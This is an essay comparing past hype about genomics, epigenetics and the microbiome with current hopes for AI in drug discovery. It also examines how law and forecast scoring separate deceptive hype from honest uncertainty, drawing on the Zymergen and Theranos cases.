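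Meloni and Testa argue that epigenetics prospered partly because its meaning was unclear. Some scientists used the word for almost anything that affects gene activity, and others only for changes that persist after the original cause has gone. The loose definition helped researchers from different fields work together, but it also made claims harder to check. The undisputed finding that cells respond to their environment could appear to support the much stronger claim that parents pass the effects of their experiences to their children through epigenetic marks. Meloni and Testa list this kind of inheritance, especially in higher organisms, among the field's main controversies.

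Moving to epigenetics was partly a reasonable scientific decision. To make sense of the variants from genome-wide studies, researchers needed to learn how cells control their genes. Doctors also use drugs that act on epigenetic marks, such as azacitidine, which the FDA approved in 2004 for a group of bone marrow disorders. But forecasts for common disease again ran ahead of the results, and few of the people making them mentioned how similar forecasts for genomics had turned out.

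The microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, attracted similar hopes. The NIH began its Human Microbiome Project in 2007, four years after the genome project ended, and enthusiasts called the microbes' genes our "second genome". For years, scientists and journalists repeated the claim that bacteria outnumber human cells by ten to one. In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo traced that figure to a rough estimate from the 1970s and calculated that the true ratio is close to one to one.

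Microbiome treatments have worked best against *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can take over the gut after antibiotics and cause severe diarrhoea. In a 2013 trial, Els van Nood and colleagues transplanted gut microbes from healthy donors into patients with repeated infections. One infusion cured 13 of 16 patients, while the standard antibiotic alone cured 4 of 13. The FDA has since approved two products based on the same principle.

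Obesity has been much harder to treat in this way. A widely publicized 2013 study found that mice given gut microbes from an obese person gained more fat than mice given microbes from a lean twin. But when Jessica Allegretti and colleagues gave 22 obese people capsules containing either microbes from a lean donor or a placebo, the two groups' weight did not differ after twelve weeks. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. As in genomics, the treatment worked for an illness with one main cause but has been much less successful for a common condition with many causes.

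## Whether AI fits the pattern

People now have many of the same hopes for artificial intelligence that they once had for genomics, and later for epigenetics and the microbiome. In genomics, sequencing improved faster than expected, but many investors lost money and most of the promised cures did not arrive, so no single verdict fits the whole field. AI's abilities, finances and medical benefits also need to be judged separately.

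### What AI can do

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

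| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
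| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still guessed too low, for two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose forecasts between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Todd also misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and a system at 2% is only five doublings from 64%.

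Todd and Collins both chose which forecasts to revisit. But unlike those on Collins's slide, several of Todd's came from a forecasting panel that fixed its questions before anyone knew the results.

The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and only by a little. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. Two other assessments reached broadly similar results. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, something they expected in a year would take about 18 months.

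The other scorecard looks worse for the leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by August and counted one success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. These five predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample. Three of the four misses had 2025 as their deadline, so they may be errors of timing like those that Todd found.

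Capability forecasts for AI have therefore mostly been too low, but that does not set AI apart from genomics, which far exceeded its technical forecasts and still fell short of most of its medical ones.

### Revenue, shares and debt

Celera had very little to sell when its shares peaked in 2000. The leading AI companies have customers, and their sales have exceeded even bold forecasts. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annual revenue of around $65 billion by then.

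Spending is far larger than that. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the five biggest cloud computing companies at more than $650 billion. If investors want 10% a year, the equipment has to bring in about $171 billion annually after running costs if it lasts five years, or about $106 billion if it lasts ten. These figures cover only one year's spending, but the companies also use some of the equipment for work unrelated to AI.

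Borrowing pays for a growing share of AI investment. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's total and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. This weakens the usual defence of bubbles, which in Janeway's version depends on shareholders rather than lenders bearing the losses. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

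Share prices had recently fallen sharply because of worries about AI companies' prospects, according to an account of a Bank of England report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, 2026). The Bank attributed the swings in prices partly to uncertainty about how quickly companies will build data centres and how much they will earn from them. Even after the falls, it considered share prices high on some measures and dependent on AI profits meeting expectations. Some of the fall may have little to do with AI, since rising interest rates also push share prices down.

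The profits must eventually come from the companies that buy AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. That was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share whose organisations were rolling AI out widely had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% reported a significant effect that accounted for at least 5% of profit. Respondents had also overestimated AI's effect on jobs, as the share who in 2025 predicted cuts was about double the share who reported them a year later.

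The flat 37% is weaker evidence of disappointment than it looks. The question was whether AI had any effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. Competition can also force companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, benefiting the public without raising profits. But a company that gains no profit from AI has less reason to pay more for it, and today's spending makes sense only if many companies do pay more. AI investors could therefore lose a lot of money on a technology that works, as Invitae's shareholders did.

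### The promise of compressed progress

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into five to ten. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post, quotes the key sentence from his original essay.

The forecast period starts only when "powerful AI" arrives. *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and added that everything he said "could very easily be wrong". He has since written that it is likely to arrive if current trends continue for another year or two, so by his own account the five to ten years have not begun.

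Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, was less guarded about the date. In 2025 he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He said designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could "maybe" cut the time to months or weeks. But much of the ten years is spent testing the drug in people, which a faster design stage does not shorten. Todd's allowance for company leaders would stretch Hassabis's decade to between ten and thirty years, though it is based on forecasts of what AI can do, which have been much easier to meet than forecasts of cures.

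Some biotechnology firms added "genomics" to their names in 2000, and genomics companies have now also adopted the language of AI. Tempus Labs, which sequences tumours, renamed itself Tempus AI before it listed on the stock exchange in 2024. Fabric Genomics, which GeneDx bought, makes software that uses AI to interpret genomes. AI may well improve both companies' products, but a change of name isn't evidence that it does.

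### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drug makers. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. They also report that few of the field's drugs have got past Phase II trials, which look for signs that a drug works before Phase III trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

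| Drug | Disease | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Beat an approved drug in a Phase III trial in June 2026; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 ml of lung capacity while those on a placebo lost 20 ml; Phase III under way |
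| Recursion's lead drug | A disorder of blood vessels in the brain | Safe in a mid-stage trial, with little evidence that it worked |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Did not get beyond an early trial |

The two best results differ in how much evidence they provide about AI. Zasocitinib is much closer to approval, but IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based simulations that began around 2016, aimed at a target researchers already knew was good. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that the drug's discoverers also used machine learning, and that there is no agreement on how much AI must be involved for a drug to count as an AI drug. Insilico used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule, so its success would be stronger evidence about AI, but its Phase II trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups.

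The most promising result may be a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck that relies on genomics. The companies sequence a patient's tumour, software picks the mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise, and Moderna makes an injection that targets them. The companies announced this year that in a Phase III melanoma trial, patients who received the injection with Merck's existing drug Keytruda went longer without the cancer returning or spreading. The trial did not compare the software's choices with those of a simpler method, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from AI.

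AI-discovered drugs pass Phase I more often than other drugs, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last into later trials. This matters because most drugs that pass Phase I fail later. About 70% of drugs pass Phase I and 33% pass Phase II, according to FDA figures that the tracker cites, and about 58% pass Phase III, so roughly 13 of every 100 drugs get through all three. Raising the Phase I rate to 90% would increase that to about 17, and doubling the Phase II rate would increase it to about 27.

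### The case that biology will slow AI

David Shaywitz, a doctor who has worked in the drug industry, co-wrote the scientific article that called AI's clinical effect "disappointingly limited" and prompted much of the recent scepticism. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) argues that AI does best when there is plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and quick, cheap and reliable feedback. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions, but predicting whether a drug will help a patient meets hardly any, because the answer comes from a trial that takes years. Shaywitz also points out that genomics and other important advances came without an obvious improvement in the drug industry's overall productivity.

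Much of AI's progress in drug discovery has come in finding molecules that attach to a chosen target. Chemists already know more than a million biologically active molecules, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. The AI researcher Daphne Koller, whom Shaywitz cites, thinks the harder problem is knowing which target drives a disease. She compares the field to a locksmith who makes better and better keys for the wrong locks. Her company uses AI to look for drugs, so she has no obvious motive to play down AI's prospects.

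Even excellent drugs can face slow trials. Amodei speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. For osteoporosis, which weakens bones, experiments on rats predict so well which drugs will work that about 84% of Phase III trials succeed. Yet the trials must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to see enough fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Companies lost interest because of this expense, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

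Some of the limits genomics ran into come from missing information, which more intelligence can't supply. Even a perfect polygenic score for type 2 diabetes would miss most future patients, because genes account for only part of the risk. AI might find interactions between genes that current scores leave out, but it can't determine from DNA what someone will eat over the next thirty years.

### The case that AI works on the bottlenecks

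Amodei anticipated much of this. His essay lists the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things and the rules for clinical trials as limits on what intelligence can achieve. He argues that sceptics think of AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He points out that scientists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

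AI already helps with two of the steps that held genomics back. AlphaMissense, which Jun Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, predicts whether a variant that alters a protein is likely to be harmful. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter changes of this kind, of which experts had classified about 0.1%. Its predictions can help doctors diagnose a child with a rare disease, although doctors need other evidence before relying on them. A later system, AlphaGenome, predicts how variants outside genes change gene activity in different tissues, information that researchers lacked for most of the locations found in genome-wide studies.

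People who doubt AI also have a poor recent record. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a bold forecast for AI in mathematics in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd put the chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. AI has since solved hundreds of other open problems, so sceptics can no longer argue that it can't contribute anything original.

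That record is much better evidence about AI's reasoning than about its medical effects, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for results in patients. Genome sequencing is on Amodei's own list of breakthroughs that drove biology forward, but drug development did not speed up to match. An advocate could answer that genomics gave scientists more data without more people to interpret it, and that AI supplies the missing workforce. That is a fair distinction, but nobody has yet shown that a shortage of scientists was what held medicine back.

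### What would separate the two views

Both sides expect AI to produce more candidate drugs more quickly, but they disagree about what share will work in patients, so counting candidates won't settle the question. The Phase II success rate of AI-discovered drugs should stay near a third if biology is the main obstacle, but rise well above that if AI is solving the harder problem of choosing targets.

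A large improvement could be detected with few results. If AI doubled the Phase II success rate to two-thirds, 20 completed trials would yield at least 11 successes about nine times in ten. Drugs with the ordinary rate would do so less than 4% of the time. But an improvement from 33% to 40% would take several hundred trials to detect, and people could argue about it for decades.

The comparison also has to be fair, because a company can raise its success rate by copying proven targets or choosing those with genetic support. AI companies would need to do better than rivals who chose equally well-supported targets, and to list their drugs before testing so that they could not drop the "AI" label from failures. Approval of zasocitinib would be good news for patients with psoriasis but would do little to show whether AI improves success rates.

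The length of clinical trials is a separate test of Amodei's forecast, which implies roughly a tenfold speed-up. If a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials, it would still take six years even if AI made everything else instant, which is less than twice as fast. AI could make up some of the difference by developing many drugs at once, but with six-year trials, a drug would have to enter trials within four years of powerful AI's arrival to be ready within ten. Shorter trials would therefore be strong evidence for Amodei's view, especially if regulators accepted early measurements in place of fractures or deaths. Such changes have been slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, hindered mainly by scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process.

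Amodei's forecast also has no starting date, so slow progress in medicine can't count against it until he or someone else states that powerful AI has arrived. Hassabis's forecast is easier to check, because a decade from 2025 ends in 2035. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off through which he is pursuing that goal, had not yet tested a drug in people but hoped to start by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Drugs that enter trials then and take the usual six years would finish in about 2032, which leaves little time for a second attempt.

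## Telling deceptive hype from honest uncertainty

If most diseases still have no cure in 2035, Hassabis's forecast will have failed, but that alone won't show that he deceived anyone. Deception depends on what speakers believe and what they want their listeners to believe, and listeners usually have to guess at both.

### What the speaker believes

Suppose the head of a diagnostics company tells an audience that its new test will save lives. If she thinks it won't and wants them to believe it will, she is lying. The lie depends on her belief, so it remains a lie even if the test later turns out to work.

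She can also mislead people with a true statement. She might say the test found four times as many cancers as ordinary screening, knowing that most listeners will forget the cancers doctors find when patients come in with symptoms. Grail has published a similar figure, though nobody has shown what its staff intended. Some philosophers consider misleading less serious than lying, because listeners draw the false conclusion themselves and could have asked another question. That excuse is weak when the listener is a patient who doesn't know what to ask.

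Some speakers don't care whether what they say is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called their talk "bullshit" in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever makes the right impression. Frankfurt thought bullshit damaged people's respect for the truth more than lying did. A company that adds "genomics" or "AI" to its name because investors like the word, without asking whether it fits, comes close to his description.

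Sincere people can misinform an audience as badly as deceptive people can. Someone who has spent ten years developing a test may honestly put its chance of success at 90% when the evidence supports 10%. A developer can also describe a long shot honestly by giving its chance as 5% and explaining why the payoff justifies the cost, as with the drug project discussed earlier. That description would still be accurate if the project failed.

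How much these differences matter depends on the decision. A patient considering buying the test mainly needs to know how good the evidence is, because an honest mistake can do as much harm as a lie. A court deciding on punishment, or a funder deciding whether to trust the speaker again, also needs to know what the speaker believed.

### Hype as a value judgement

Intemann's definition of hype depends on what the audience needs and how much evidence is enough, regardless of what the speaker intended. For the evidence standard, Intemann follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that the amount of evidence a claim needs depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

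Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Donald Trump and other presidents promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on the basis of a few small studies. Those studies justified running trials, but not encouraging the public to take the drug. Lupus patients who depended on it faced shortages, and some people with COVID-19 refused to join trials of other treatments. Intemann's account fits this case because it explains how the same evidence can justify one claim and not another.

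It is less decisive when people disagree about which mistake would be worse. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical leaching from plastic cages and bottles, was damaging the eggs of laboratory mice. She warned the public although there was little evidence about its effects on people, and the plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning may have been reasonable because babies were drinking from bottles that contained BPA. A manufacturer who worried more about needless regulation could accept the same facts and disagree.

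Parents of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy may think it worse to miss a treatment that works than to try one that doesn't, so they may find a company's optimism appropriate. A health service that has to pay millions for the drug could call the same statements hype. Intemann accepts that such disagreements will happen, but the account offers no way to decide who is right.

Intemann also allows more enthusiasm in grant applications because the readers are experts, but expertise protects them less than this account assumes. Experts can judge the science, but they often can't check an applicant's odds of success, and in candidate-gene research many shared the applicants' mistaken belief.

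Another difficulty is assigning blame. Intemann says that hype can be unintentional, but also that it amounts to recklessness, which in law usually means ignoring a known risk. A scientist who exaggerates without noticing is careless, or negligent in legal terms, and that difference decides many court cases.

The account is more useful as a criticism of how researchers measure hype. Some count how often articles mention benefits and risks, but an article can give equal space to both and still leave readers with a false picture. One such study found that 61% of North American articles about the gene-editing tool CRISPR discussed risks or concerns, and described the coverage as fairly balanced. Intemann objects that many of the articles worried about "designer babies", a distant possibility, which could draw attention away from more immediate problems such as unintended edits.

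Intemann adds that hype gives people good reason to distrust a speaker even if they never believed the exaggeration, because the speaker was willing to put them at risk. This is a claim about whether trust is deserved, so surveys showing that people still trust genomics don't refute it.

### What US law allows

In American securities law, both the speaker's state of mind and the kind of statement matter. The simplest case is a false statement about the present, such as "our test has passed its trial" when it has failed. Shareholders who sue for fraud must show that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, that they lost money because of it, and that the company acted with scienter, meaning it intended to deceive or was reckless about deceiving.

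Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and nobody can win a case over it alone. In 2000 a federal appeals court classed Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." as puffery in a suit brought by Pizza Hut. A court would probably treat Nucleus's "Have your best baby" the same way, but not its projected 14.3-point difference in IQ. The rule assumes that vague praise doesn't influence people, which is doubtful, since companies pay for slogans expecting them to work. It also gives sellers of new technology a reason to stay vague. "Our test will transform medicine" is safer to say than "our test cut late-stage cancer by 20%", although only the second claim can be checked.

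Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in 1995, when companies complained that every missed forecast brought a lawsuit. Shareholders can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Many courts treat either condition as enough, so specific warnings can protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe.

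The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present, and it doesn't bind the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. Congress also excluded initial public offerings, when a company first sells shares to the public and investors have the least experience of its forecasts. For years, many companies that merged with a SPAC assumed this exclusion didn't apply to them, which helps explain why they published such distant revenue forecasts. The SEC closed this gap in 2024, three years after 23andMe and the company that became GeneDx went public this way.

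In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when a company's statement of opinion can make it liable to investors. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes, and when it sold shares it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued, arguing that the opinion was a false statement because it had turned out wrong.

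The court disagreed, holding that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves mistaken. But an opinion can break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker leaves out something important about its basis. The court's example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyer's advice. Investors would assume that the company had checked, but not that all the evidence agreed, so a company need not disclose every fact that points the other way.

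Under this rule, a founder who says "we believe our test will reduce cancer deaths" isn't liable merely because a trial fails. She could be liable if her own statisticians had told her the test probably wouldn't work and she didn't disclose this.

Different laws require proof of different degrees of fault. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue over false statements in the company's registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive. The SEC needs to prove only negligence in cases under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act.

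### Zymergen

Zymergen aimed to replace products made from oil with biologically made ones. By 2020 it had raised more than $800 million privately and had one product to sell, Hyaline, a film for the touch screens of foldable devices. It had planned to go public only after Hyaline was earning substantial revenue. But it was spending its cash quickly and investors were buying, so it listed in April 2021, before Hyaline had earned anything, and raised about $530 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Zymergen Inc* (2024), the order that settled the case, describes what investors heard and what the company's staff thought.

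Zymergen told investors that the display market for its Hyaline film was worth more than $1 billion in 2020. Its finance team calculated this by multiplying the estimated size of each market by an estimated price. Two markets, rigid touch sensors and fingerprint readers built into screens, made up all but about $10 million of the total. The sales team had already failed in both because customers found the film too expensive or unnecessary. The finance team also assumed a price of $100 per square metre in these markets, where the leading films cost about $20. At $20, the total would have been about $200 million.

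Zymergen's sales team made its own estimate before the company published the $1 billion figure. The team left out the two unsuitable markets, used realistic prices and arrived at between $42 million and $100 million for 2021. The SEC found that Zymergen had no reasonable process for reconciling the two estimates.

Something similar happened with revenue. The finance team asked the sales team for its most confident forecast for each customer. For 2021 to 2023, these forecasts were 60% to 70% below what management had forecast a few months earlier. The finance team then halved the figure for 2021, the first year investors would be able to check, but asked for much higher figures for 2022 and 2023. The sales team complied, and its changes added about $740 million to total forecast revenue for 2022 to 2025. The finance team raised the figures again before giving them to research analysts, whose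 reports investors would read.

Zymergen called these forecasts "conservative". Analysts could reasonably take that to mean that the company's own staff expected at least as much, though it may sound like puffery. On 24 May, in its first call with analysts as a listed company, Zymergen said that customers' testing was "progressing in line with expectations". At least three major customers had already dropped out of its short-term sales plans, and another was buying a competitor's product. On 3 August the company admitted that it expected no product revenue that year, and its shares fell by about 76%. A competitor agreed to buy it in 2022 for about a tenth of its value at listing.

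The SEC relied on the two provisions that do not require proof of intent or recklessness, and found that Zymergen "knew or should have known" that its claims were misleading. Zymergen agreed to a penalty of $30 million, about 6% of what it had raised, without admitting or denying the findings. Because the company had gone bankrupt in 2023, the SEC had to join its unsecured creditors. The trust winding up the company was to pay $5 million first, then as much of the rest as it could afford. The order does not penalise any of Zymergen's managers. Investors have been pursuing their own case, and a court let them include venture capital funds that had backed Zymergen, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog.

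An SEC official called the company's claims "unsupported hype", but the order doesn't establish that anyone lied. The finance staff may have believed their $1 billion figure, and whoever spoke to analysts may not have known how the forecasts had grown. A company can mislead investors without any employee lying, if two departments hold different views and investors hear only the more flattering one. It is harder to see how someone who knew about the extra $740 million could sincerely have called the result conservative.

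### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, claimed that its device could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. At its height, investors valued the company at $9 billion. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*, Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, were charged with telling investors that Theranos ran patients' tests on its own machines when they knew it also used machines bought from other manufacturers. They were also charged with forecasting revenue of more than $100 million for 2014 and about $1 billion for 2015 when they knew it would be negligible or modest.

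Holmes and Balwani had separate trials, with different results.

| Charges | Holmes (January 2022) | Balwani (July 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against individual investors | Guilty on three counts; jury could not agree on three | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against individual patients | Not guilty on three counts; judge dismissed one | Guilty |
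| Prison sentence | 135 months | 155 months |

Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts don't mean that the tests were reliable. The jury had to decide whether she personally intended to defraud patients, and the evidence on that was probably weaker because she dealt directly with investors, while patients mostly saw advertisements. A second jury convicted Balwani on the patient counts in a trial over the same tests.

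In February 2025 a federal appeal court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions, their sentences and an order to repay $452 million (Nguyen, 2025, *USA v. Holmes*). Judge Nguyen called the promise of hundreds of tests from a drop of blood a "mirage" (CBS News, *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*). The court amended its opinion in December 2025 but upheld the convictions again, and the Supreme Court has since refused to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

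Holmes was still in a Texas prison in September 2026, and her request to President Trump for early release was pending (Adams, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*). Her victims have learned that she will move to a halfway house on 23 August 2027 (Lindsay, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*).

Holmes may well have believed in her goal. Juror Wayne Kaatz later told ABC News that the jury thought she did. At her sentencing, her lawyer argued that greed had not motivated her, and the prosecutor replied that "the ends don't justify the means", according to The Irish Times' *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to 135 months in prison for Theranos fraud* (2022). Both could be right, because someone can sincerely expect a machine to work in five years and still lie about what it does today. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis*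 (2025) that obtaining money through an important lie can be fraud even if the liar never meant the victim to lose money.

Prosecutors hoped that a long sentence would curb the "hubris and hyperbole" of the technology boom, according to Fortune's *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to more than 11 years in prison* (2022). The effect on ordinary hype may be small, because the case against Holmes concerned machines that already existed and revenue that she knew was not coming. It does little to deter founders who exaggerate only what a technology will do in fifteen years.

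### What protects each audience

Investors have the most developed legal protection against exaggeration, although even they can't do much about vague praise.

| Audience | Main protection | Who can enforce it | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and its funders | Expert review; rules against invented data; laws against false claims for federal money | Universities, research agencies, Justice Department | Hopeful forecasts in speeches, interviews and grant applications |
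| Investors | Securities and fraud law | SEC, prosecutors, shareholders | Puffery, sincere opinions with a fair basis, forecasts with good warnings |
| Customers | FDA rules for medical devices; laws against deceptive advertising | FDA, Federal Trade Commission, states, customers | Laboratory developed tests, which companies can mostly sell without showing that patients benefit |
| Prospective hires | Fraud law; in California, section 970 for people who move house | Mainly the employee | False claims that the employer believed |

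In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that a researcher's invented data had supported applications for federal grants. Nobody has faced a penalty of that kind for promising that gene-based drugs would arrive by 2020. This difference in treatment is reasonable, because a law against optimistic forecasts would require officials to decide which ones were justified, and cautious scientists might stop making forecasts. But the public then has to judge forecasts for itself.

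Customers have better protection against sincere overconfidence, at least in principle. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove that an advertiser meant to deceive, and it expects companies to have good scientific evidence before they make health claims. But it can pursue only a few companies at a time, and the finding against Nucleus came from an industry body whose recommendations are voluntary.

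An employee who sues must usually prove that the employer knew a claim was false, which is why Howard lost his case against Tanium.

### Practical tests

People deciding whether to rely on a claim can't wait for a court, but they can ask some of the same questions.

- **Do private and public estimates match?** At Zymergen they differed by a factor of ten or more. Outsiders rarely see internal estimates, so they have to look for indirect evidence, such as founders selling their shares early or a patent that describes something less impressive than the advertisements. A seller who offers a refund if a treatment fails is showing some confidence in it.
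- **Does the speaker give odds, dates and denominators?** A denominator is the number that a figure is a share of. Grail's "four to seven times more cancers" would look much smaller if it included the cancers that doctors find without screening.
- **What kind of evidence is there?** Results in mice, a trial without a comparison group and a randomised trial support very different claims. For a genetic test, buyers should also ask whether the evidence concerns clinical validity or clinical utility. Early evidence is no sign of deception if the speaker presents it as early.
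- **Does the speaker report bad news promptly?** Zymergen's customers were leaving in the spring, and investors learned of it in August. The researchers who treated Jesse Gelsinger were late in reporting serious side effects in earlier patients.
- **Does the claim change after it fails?** Caulfield describes a succession of promised revolutions in genetics, beginning with gene therapy, moving on to genes that strongly predict disease, and then to personalised medicine. Changing a claim can be the right response to evidence, as when British policy turned towards rare disease. What matters is whether the speaker admits that the old claim was wrong or carries on as if the new one had been the plan all along.

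Critics of hype should pass these tests too. In *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017) called for more modesty and honesty from scientists. They plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in four countries and found no break in the trend after the genome project. They concluded that the project had no noticeable global effect on health or drug development, but their graphs contain no information about drug development. They also state that revolutionary discoveries seem to come from individual scientists with small groups, but offer no count of discoveries to support this. Their complaint about overpromising is fair, but some of their own claims go beyond their evidence.

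### Scoring forecasts

When speakers give probabilities, anyone can check them afterwards. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple method. For each forecast, 1 is subtracted from the stated probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and the result is squared. The average of these squares is the Brier score. Zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose that only one of ten claims comes true. A speaker who gave each a 90% chance scores 0.81 on each of the nine failures and 0.01 on the success:

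(9 × 0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.73

A speaker who said 10% each time scores 0.01 on each failure and 0.81 on the success:

(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. A speaker who gives ten claims a 90% chance each and gets only one right does much worse. If the claims were independent and each really had a 90% chance, the probability of one or fewer coming true would be about 1 in 110 million, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If they all depended on the same assumption, as many forecasts for common disease did, the record is closer to one big mistake than to nine separate ones.

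Over many forecasts, people get the best Brier score by stating the odds they really believe. The score is therefore better than a count of hits, which rewards anyone who predicts only near-certainties. But the speaker who said 10% every time was well calibrated without having any idea which claim would succeed. Someone who had given the successful claim 55% and the others 5% would have scored 0.02.

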